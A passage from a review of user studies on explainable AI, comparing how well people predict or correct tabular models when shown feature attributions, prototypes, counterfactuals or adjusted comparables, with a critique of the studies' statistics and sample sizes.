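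Twenty crowdworkers in each group practised on 15 items with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Shown with the item | Network, 16 training examples | Network, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Weights of an additive model | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Price only | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

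The LIME group did significantly better than every other group (p = .007 or lower). The SHAP group may have failed because SHAP added little useful information. Even after 1,000 examples, the network did little better with SHAP than with the price alone. LIME did provide useful information, but the LIME group scored 25 points below a network with about as much practice. Scores in the LIME group varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many of its members, but not all, had learned how to use the weights.

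The instructions also affected how people used the numbers. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant the measurement's value contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that a longer item would cost more, and applied that rule instead of learning from the feedback. The rule works for slopes but not for Shapley values, although both appear on screen as a signed number beside each feature. The researchers removed the definition from the final study.

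The ranking reversed when people judged whether a model had a fault caused by its training data. For some models, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners in the training data with the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. People looking at charts of 1,000 explanations were right 67.4 per cent of the time with SHAP and 48.0 per cent with LIME, and the networks also did better with SHAP. Feature attribution methods are therefore good for different things, and a result for LIME may not hold for SHAP.

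### What the program's score leaves out

Chen and colleagues also compared their networks with the people in Hase and Bansal's income experiment. After 16 examples, the networks predicted the income model's output correctly 94.2 per cent of the time with LIME, 89.2 per cent with Anchors and 82.3 per cent with no explanation. People's scores were lower but in the same order.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the networks had an easier task. They saw the explanation of each case they were predicting, including LIME's estimate of the output. Hase and Bansal had designed their tests to prevent this. When the networks received only the LIME weights, without the intercept, the sum or the estimate, their accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.3 per cent, slightly below their accuracy with Anchors. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was 96.3 per cent with the weights alone and 100 per cent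 with the full version. So the printed total makes LIME easier to use, at least for a network trained on few examples.

A high score can't show that people will use the information. A network can benefit from a long explanation that would overwhelm a person. In the furniture pilots, people struggled with as few as three features, so the final task had only two. The networks also learned only from their training examples, whereas people bring their own knowledge of the subject, right or wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, and advise against reading much into small differences between scores.

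### Four ways to use a table of weights

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoAX from think-aloud sessions with 20 students. It simulates how people use explanations, including the mistakes they make. The students predicted a model's output from five features, with no explanation, with signed attributions, or with importance scores. The importance scores were the same as the attributions, except that features counting against the prediction were set to zero. CoAX represents four strategies, plus random guessing.

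| Strategy | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Watches the same few columns in every case and recalls similar cases | "High-alcohol wines were usually Type 2" |
| Salient features | Watches the columns with the largest scores in this case and recalls cases with similar values there | "Alcohol and sulphates matter here, and both are high, as in an earlier Type 2 wine" |
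| Attribution sum | Decides which way each feature points and adds up the evidence | "Sulphates suggest Type 1, but the rest outweigh them" |
| Importance pattern | Ignores the wine's values and looks for patterns in the scores | "If acidity matters more than alcohol, it's Type 1" |

The examples are paraphrased or invented. The last strategy is a mistake because a feature's score depends on the feature's value, and the same score can occur with different predictions.

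Three of the strategies rely on comparison with remembered cases. CoAX gives a remembered case x′ the weight

S(x, x′) = exp(−α d(x, x′) + A), where A = −0.5 ln(t)

Here d is the distance between the cases on the features the person attends to, α is how sharply the person distinguishes near cases from far ones, and t is the time since they saw x′. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and the person forgets it once A falls below a threshold. The chance of answering "Type 1" is the Type 1 cases' share of the total weight. If the person remembers two Type 1 wines with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and one Type 2 wine with a weight of 0.3, the chance is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75 per cent.

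For the attribution sum, the formula is

P(Type 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ζ Σ aᵣyᵣ))

where aᵣ is the size of feature r's score, yᵣ is +1 if it points to Type 1 and −1 if it points to Type 2, and ζ is how strongly the person responds to the total. Signed attributions display yᵣ. With importance scores, the person has to work it out from earlier cases.

### Reading the weights and learning from them

To fit the model, Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited people online and kept the 335 who passed a comprehension check, excluding another 165. Each person worked with one dataset (wine quality, forest cover or income) and either one type of explanation or none. They completed two sessions, each with 10 practice cases and 36 test cases. People given explanations saw them in half of the test cases. The table shows how often people predicted the model's output correctly.

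| Explanation | Wine | Forest cover | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, in view | 83.8% | 94.7% | 85.8% |
| Importance scores, in view | 65.4% | 61.7% | 80.1% |
| Attributions, hidden at test | 66.7% | 56.6% | 79.7% |
| Importance scores, hidden at test | 69.1% | 58.6% | 73.7% |
| None at any time | 61.3% | 58.0% | 68.4% |

While the explanation was visible, people shown attributions did better than people shown importance scores, by 18 points on wine and 33 on forest cover. The 6-point lead on income was not significant. But the attributions were for the same case people were predicting, so they could find the answer by comparing the bars on each side. On forest cover, people did this almost perfectly, but once the bars were removed, they did no better than the group without explanations.

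Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had practised with explanations kept a significant advantage when tested without them. Their detailed results support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on wine. On income, the group that had practised with attributions was 11 points ahead of the group without explanations, and the importance-score group was 5 points ahead, but neither difference was significant.

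In *Rules or Weights?*, the weights were the same for every case, and people used them about as well from memory. LIME and SHAP weights change from case to case, so a person has to work out a general pattern from ten examples. This may be why people learn so little about the model from attributions that are easy to read.

The fitted strategies support that explanation. When participants could see the attributions, CoAX matched every session to a strategy of summing them, excluding the 14 per cent of participants whose answers looked like guessing. With the bars hidden, that strategy fitted only 32 to 65 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset, and the rest fitted a strategy of watching a few fixed columns.

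People who saw importance scores used different strategies. The attribution sum was the most accurate strategy and fitted 37 to 39 per cent of sessions. Another 22 to 35 per cent fitted the sensitive-features strategy, which ignores the explanation. Removing the signs simplifies the display but also removes the cue that leads people to the best strategy.

### When adding up the bars gives the wrong answer

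Adding up SHAP values can mislead people who don't know the starting value. Suppose the invented loan model assesses an applicant with an income of 46, a debt of 15 and 1 late payment. The attributions are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.3, so all three count towards refusal. But the average applicant scores 1.5, so this one scores +0.5 and the model approves the loan. A reader who adds up only the attributions will get −1.0 and predict a refusal. Hase and Bansal's participants saw LIME's intercept and total, which protected them from the equivalent mistake.

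The weights may also approximate the model poorly. Compared with other strategies, relying on the largest scores or on patterns in the scores worked less well on the wine data than on the other datasets. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that linear weights may have misrepresented the wine model, in which case a person could add the weights correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### Does CoAX describe people better than simpler programs?

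Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour program and a small neural network. They trained these rivals on the same ten practice cases and adjusted their settings to match each person's answers. One measure of fit, the negative log-likelihood, is the average surprise at each answer the person gave. Lower is better, and a program that always gives both answers a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69. The other measure, BIC, adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter:

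BIC = k ln(n) + 2n × (average surprise per answer)

where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of answers, here 18.

| Explanation | CoAX, surprise | Best rival, surprise | CoAX, BIC | Best rival, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attributions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX has the lowest surprise throughout, but with attributions, both the neural network and the nearest-neighbour program (22.3) have a better BIC. The published figures imply that the BIC calculation there penalised CoAX for about five parameters and the network for two. Five is a lot for describing people who mostly add up a few bars. CoAX's lower surprise also comes partly from its flexibility, since the researchers chose its strategy and parameters to fit the same 18 answers. The evidence for CoAX is better for importance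 scores, where people used several strategies and CoAX leads on both measures.

Simulated participants came within 4 points of people's accuracy on wine and forest cover. On income, they scored 3 to 8 points below people in all five conditions. The gap could arise because CoAX uses only the cases it has been given, while most people already have some idea of who earns well.

The rivals also did worse than people when attributions were shown, perhaps because ten practice cases were too few for them to learn to add the bars. In the method of Chen and colleagues, a trained program's low score may likewise mean that the program learns slowly, not that the explanation lacks information, so it is worth checking whether the score rises with more training.

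Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to simulate experiments they had not run. In one simulation, adding features made predictions harder without an explanation but easier with attributions. They present this as a hypothesis to test with people. CoAX has no strategies for rules yet, and they have only sketched how it might handle counterfactuals and other examples.

### Adjusting a comparable sale

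A similar case doesn't show how much each feature contributes to the prediction. If a neighbouring house is larger but in worse condition, the reader has to decide what each difference is worth. Property valuers do this by starting from the sale price of a comparable house and adjusting it for one difference after another. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted this procedure in *Comparables XAI* to explain a model's predictions.

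In their tutorial example, a comparable house sold for $600,000. Each step changes one feature to match the house being valued.

| Step | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of the comparable house | | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $526,000 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,800 |

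The published total is $570,700 because of rounding. The same procedure adjusts a second comparable from $710,000 to $662,300. The two houses get weights of 46 and 54 per cent according to their similarity to the target, so the estimate is 0.46 × $570,700 + 0.54 × $662,300, or about $620,200. Without the adjustments it would be $659,400.

The intermediate houses are counterfactuals, and the adjustments resemble feature attributions measured from a real house instead of an average one. Unlike SHAP, the chain uses only one order of features, so the size of a step may depend on which steps came before it.

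A program chooses the chain by minimising its distance from the model's predictions, with penalties for changing many features at once, changing the same feature twice, reversing direction or taking uneven steps. These penalties make the chain easier to follow but less faithful. In the example, the model's predictions fall by $49,800 between the comparable and the target, while the steps add up to a fall of $29,200. The chain also makes questionable steps easy to see, such as adding $44,800 for being a twentieth of a mile closer to downtown, which few valuers would do.

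### More accurate estimates, but why?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 330 people recruited online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four versions, with one to four comparables per case:

- the comparables alone, with an average weighted by similarity
- a linear regression fitted to the comparables
- comparables adjusted in a single step, using LIME weights calculated around each one
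- comparables adjusted by the chain

Participants gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. With the chain, the midpoints of these ranges were closer to the true value than with the other versions (p < .0001), and the ranges were narrower (p = .0008). The other three versions did not differ significantly, so adjustments helped only when they followed the model's curves. Adding a second comparable reduced errors (p < .0001), but errors rose again from three comparables to four (p = .0014).

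People may not have followed the chain's steps at all. Every version displayed an estimate of the true value, and the chain's estimates were the most accurate in tests without people, so a participant who copied the number on the screen would have done best with the chain. In an earlier think-aloud study with 25 students, one said that after a few cases he was convinced by the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the steps. Testing a group that saw the chain's estimate without its steps would show how much the steps added.

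Unlike in the other tasks in this section, participants estimated the true price rather than the model's output, so better estimates don't show that they understood the model better. No group saw attributions for the target house itself, so the experiment also can't show whether comparable houses help more than feature weights.

The comparables gave people a way to correct the model. Each one showed the model's prediction beside the actual price. Some students in the think-aloud study noticed when the model had been too low on every comparable and raised their own estimates, but they found the model's errors hard to use when they went in both directions. Participants in the income experiment likewise overruled the model mainly when it was wrong about both neighbours.

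Five property professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked changing one feature at a time, which matched their own practice. One objected that the intermediate houses have no market prices, so each step adds uncertainty. The objection is fair when the chain of houses is used as evidence of value, but less fair when it is used to describe the model, which makes a prediction for every intermediate house.

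### The case for prototypes

Karolczak and Stefanowski (*Overlooked and Underutilized*, 2026) argue that researchers who explain tabular predictions rely too much on weights and should use prototypes more. They cite psychological research suggesting that people classify things by comparing them with a typical member of a category. Weights require mental arithmetic, whereas people can recognise a familiar pattern quickly and save careful analysis for cases that look wrong. Prototypes also show where the data are, so people can see when a case is far from every prototype and have a reason to distrust the prediction. Neither a weight nor a basic counterfactual shows this.

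Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that a whole row with hundreds of columns is hard to take in, so they favour "prototypical parts", small groups of features with limits on their values. A part for luxury property might be an area of at least 250 square metres, within 2 kilometres of the centre, and built in 2020 or later. This resembles an Anchors rule, except that the model itself would use the part to make its prediction. They say that no existing network can discover such parts across tabular datasets in general.

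They ran no experiment with users. To support the claim that people prefer examples to attributions, they cite a study that used images, text and audio, where a person can take in an example at a glance. They also cite experiments in which weights failed to help people catch a model's errors, but this evidence against weights doesn't show that prototypes would help. They acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied settings.

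The experiments on tabular data give their argument limited support. Hase and Bansal's prototypes barely raised accuracy on the income data. In the CoAX experiment, people without explanations compared each case with ones they remembered, largely as the psychological theory predicts, and predicted the model correctly only 58 to 68 per cent of the time. People who could see signed bars added them up and were correct 84 to 95 per cent of the time. With five features, adding up bars was a better way to predict the model than comparing cases, though comparing cases may come naturally.

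That comparison is not entirely fair to prototypes, because people could almost read the answer off the bars, and the arithmetic might be too hard with dozens of columns. Prototypes might also reveal errors better, and Karolczak and Stefanowski expect this when the prototype clashes with the reader's own idea of a typical case. But a prototype might make a wrong prediction look familiar, as similar cases did with handwritten digits.

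## Why the experiments disagree

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, prototypes barely helped people predict an income model's outputs, but in Chen and Liao's, records of similar people helped participants reject a different income model's wrong predictions. For models that predict reoffending, Wang and Yin's results favoured feature attributions, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that only diverse counterfactuals helped people when the model was wrong. Results like these often don't conflict, because the experiments use "example" or "counterfactual" to mean different things.

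### A point or a range

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual for the same loan refusals in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024). A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as an applicant income of $854. A region counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model approves every application within all the ranges. Each of 252 online participants saw one kind, laid out as a table, sentences or number lines. They answered 12 questions about which change would secure approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal.

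People who saw regions got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points (p < .001). The layout made no measurable difference to these scores. Two versions of one format therefore differed by about 31 percentage points, while Hase and Bansal's best and worst formats on the income data differed by 11.

Regions did better largely because they contain more information. In the invented loan model, a point counterfactual for the first refused applicant might be an income of 51 with a debt of 15. A region might be an income of 51 to 60 with a debt of 10 to 16. Both leave the two late payments unchanged. The least favourable case in the region still scores +0.05, so a reader knows that the loan would still be approved if the debt rose to 16. Someone who has only the point must guess. Of the 125 people shown points, 45 described judging how "close" an application came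 to the point, a method that isn't guaranteed to match the model's decision.

According to VanNostrand and colleagues, Wang and Yin's counterfactuals improved understanding of the reoffending model about as much as feature importance did. Those counterfactuals were points, and regions might have improved understanding more than feature importance did.

### Whose idea of a small change?

Software that returns a point has to choose among many possible ones, and it usually looks for a small change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people choose the same way. They measured the size of a change as

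Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the old and new values of feature i and wᵢ is how hard that feature is to change. Plain proximity, the usual measure, sets every wᵢ to 1.

In a pilot, 20 crowdworkers considered 20 refused loans, each with two routes to approval. One route was closer by plain proximity, and the other by weights the researchers had chosen. People preferred the first in 63.81 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. Their reasons varied. One person would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, which the researchers' weights had treated as the harder change.

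Choudhury and colleagues then estimated separate weights for each of 41 people from 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a strength β and sets the chance that a person prefers changing feature i to changing feature j at

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The weight wᵢ is −βᵢ, so a feature that someone readily changes gets a low weight. In a second session, people chose the route closer by their own weights over the one closer by plain proximity 80.2 per cent of the time. They also had limits on what they would change; one participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20 per cent because that would require a new job.

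These preferences are about what to do, which is different from understanding. An applicant who cannot earn more has no use for a counterfactual about income, but a loan officer who wants to know the model's income threshold needs one. An experimenter who accepts the software's default may test counterfactuals that suit neither person. Ibrahim and colleagues let DiCE search at random, while Lee and Chew kept its changes plausible, so their results for "DiCE counterfactuals" concern quite different explanations. The same caution applies to attributions, since LIME did better than SHAP when people judged furniture prices and worse when they looked for faults in training data.

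### Explanations that people skip

Participants may also ignore the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether a university student would drop out, based on a table of grades, credits, debts and family background. They made a first choice, saw the model's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw feature importance as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

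In the groups with charts and text, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden test probably underestimates how much people read, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the model agreed with every participant's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that didn't. The fast readers weren't careless about the task, either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people hurried through the easy cases.

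| Presentation | Time on final choice, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the model's answer, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The last column covers cases where the model disagreed with the person's first choice. Longer explanations seem to have persuaded people more, but not to have better helped them tell good advice from bad. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched in 77 per cent of cases when the model was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong.

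However, the comparison between presentations is flawed because the suggestions also differed. Spillner and colleagues tested highlights and no explanation in a first round, with suggestions they had scripted. They tested charts and text in a second round, with suggestions from a real model and explanations from SHAP. Some of the difference in switching could come from the suggestions.

Two experiments could measure very different effects for the same explanation if only one made sure that people read it. If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy by ten points but only one person in four reads it, the group's average accuracy rises by 2.5 points. Hase and Bansal taught students in person and screened them, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded hundreds of people who failed a comprehension check. Attributions did well in both experiments, but an office worker with a queue of applications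 may read them much less carefully.

### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer, so even a careful reader may gain nothing from an explanation that doesn't help with this. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

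Fok and Weld illustrate the argument with a maze. A model predicts that there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long time, but checking one takes a few seconds, so a person can accept the good answers and work on the rest. The check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule it out, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one runs through a wall. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, one highlighted path would hardly help. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

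They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, explanations helped people and models do better together than either did alone. These five tasks all involved mazes or questions with answers that people could check, and none used tabular data. The list provides little evidence about which format is best, because it classifies Wang and Yin's two tasks under feature importance and omits the neighbours and counterfactuals that they also tested.

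In the invented loan example, an officer could query the model to check the refused applicant's attributions, counterfactual and rule, but not to check whether the applicant would repay. If the officer's task were to predict the model's decision on another applicant, the same rule could provide the answer for anyone it covers. An explanation may therefore do well in a simulation test and fail in a decision task, even if both experiments were done correctly.

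Sometimes no explanation could help a person make the right decision. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical features, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. If 70 of every 100 applicants with the same record would default, the best policy based on the table is to refuse them all, which is wrong 30 times. An experimenter who scores each decision by its outcome will count those 30 refusals as overreliance, although nobody could have identified them from the table. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by strategy, meaning whether the person followed the model where it was likely to do better than they would.

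Their argument fits most of the results on tables, and it allows for partial checks. Chen and Liao's participants could partly check the income model's prediction for a person when they could see that it had been wrong about both of that person's neighbours, because those two mistakes were good evidence that it was wrong about the person too.

The theory's weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact. If verifiability is a matter of degree, anyone can call an explanation verifiable once it has helped. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to measure verifiability beforehand and use it to predict which explanations will improve decisions. They could, for example, compare how long people take to confirm an answer with the explanation and how long they take to work it out alone.

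### A similar picture and a similar row

The best results for examples come from experiments on images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 online participants whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Half saw photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and half saw photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence, and most also saw either a heat map of important pixels or the three nearest training images with the predicted label.

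| Shown with the photograph | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest images than with GradCAM or the heat map made without the network (p < .035). The nearest images led to significantly worse results than confidence alone when the task was to identify dog breeds (p < .024). Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge, since most people know everyday objects but few can tell similar breeds apart.

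*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar advantage for examples in mushroom picking. Nearest-neighbour examples improved decisions more than GradCAM heat maps or explanations based on visual concepts did, although the effects varied between mushrooms.

There are good reasons to expect a different ranking with tables. Rows of data are harder to compare than photographs. One of the ImageNet photographs showed a bee-eater that the network had classified as a lorikeet, and a person who sees it beside three lorikeets can compare beak, colour and shape at a glance. But to decide whether an applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 14 resembles one with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, readers have to know how much a thousand of income matters compared with a thousand of debt, which is part of what they were supposed to learn from the explanation.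 Also, while identical photographs show the same bird, identical rows can have different outcomes.

Attributions, on the other hand, are less informative for images than for tables. A heat map shows which regions influenced the network's prediction, but not what in those regions mattered or whether it counted for or against the label. In a table, an attribution has a sign and refers to a named column. Since images suit examples better than attributions, the ImageNet result is weak evidence about predictions on loans or reoffending.

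The mix of cases also matters. The network misclassified two-thirds of the photographs, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it. When they reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match how often each kind occurs, people who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people who also saw heat maps were right up to 88.8 per cent of the time. Heat maps that seemed useless on a sample full of errors therefore helped somewhat when the mix of photographs was more typical.

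### What the pooled results can separate

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, which should average out some of these peculiarities. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of people's scores. The result is called the standardised mean difference. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised mean difference of 0.1 means a gap of one percentage point.

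Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found 11 comparisons between people who saw predictions with explanations and people who saw only the predictions. The average difference was 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Individual results ranged from −0.55 for Anchors rules on reoffending to 1.36 for the examples in van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment. Only six comparisons used tabular data. One of these tested examples, one tested feature importance with nine people in each group, and none tested counterfactuals, so Schemmer and colleagues could not rank the formats.

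*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to predictions improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16, p = .02), which is less than one point if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Studies with a high risk of bias reported a larger effect (0.28) than those with a low risk (0.05). Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

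| Format | Effect compared with predictions alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, including Anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the effect in the first row is significant, but the three formats did not differ significantly from one another (p = .49). The data are too imprecise to support Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. A rough calculation from the intervals puts the lead of attributions over counterfactuals between −0.12 and 0.38 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, attributions could be almost four points better or about one point worse.

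Haag's grouping also causes problems because it combines counterfactuals with Anchors rules, and tabular data with text and images. He leaves out experiments in which people predict the model's output, so his averages don't measure simulatability.

The largest synthesis so far addresses the question less directly, because it excluded simple predictive models and did not compare explanation formats. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations (p = .002). But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis cannot separate the effect of explanations from other differences between experiments that used them and those that did not.

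### How many people would it take?

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference of five percentage points between two formats, with an 80 per cent chance of success and the usual threshold of .05. The number of people needed for each format is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / 5²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's accuracy, in points. In the tabular experiments that Schemmer and colleagues collected, σ was between about 5 and 15. With σ at 10, the formula gives 63 people per format.

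But σ depends on how many cases each person judges, because a score from a few cases is mostly luck. If people are right about 60 per cent of the time and their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, then

σ² = 5² + 100² × 0.6 × 0.4 / m

for m cases per person. The last column of the table is for an experiment that compares all four formats in pairs, with a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons.

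| Cases per person | σ | People per format, two formats | Total people, four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 205 | 1,260 |
| 16 | 13 | 110 | 680 |
| 32 | 10 | 63 | 388 |

Cau and Spano's loan experiment was the only one that compared all four formats for decisions. It had about 48 people per group and eight scored cases. On these assumptions, a simple comparison of two of its formats had a 27 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference, even without a correction for multiple tests. Comparing how well people detect errors requires far more people, because only three of the eight predictions were wrong. With three cases per person, the formula gives about 520 people per format. Detecting a difference as small as Haag's average of 0.09 would require about 1,940 per format.

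Chance alone could therefore explain many of the disagreements about which format is best. If one format is truly one point better than another, two experiments of that size would put different formats ahead 48 per cent of the time. Even with a true lead of five points, they would disagree 16 per cent of the time.

Finding out why two results differ takes even more people. Suppose attributions beat counterfactuals by five points more on reoffending than on forest cover. To detect that difference with 16 cases per person, an experimenter would need four groups of 220 people. That is 880 people in total, four times as many as for a single comparison of two formats.

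To reach a result about loans in general, an experiment needs many different applications as well as many participants. In Cau and Spano's experiment, everyone judged the same few applications, and recruiting more people would not have made up for that small number.
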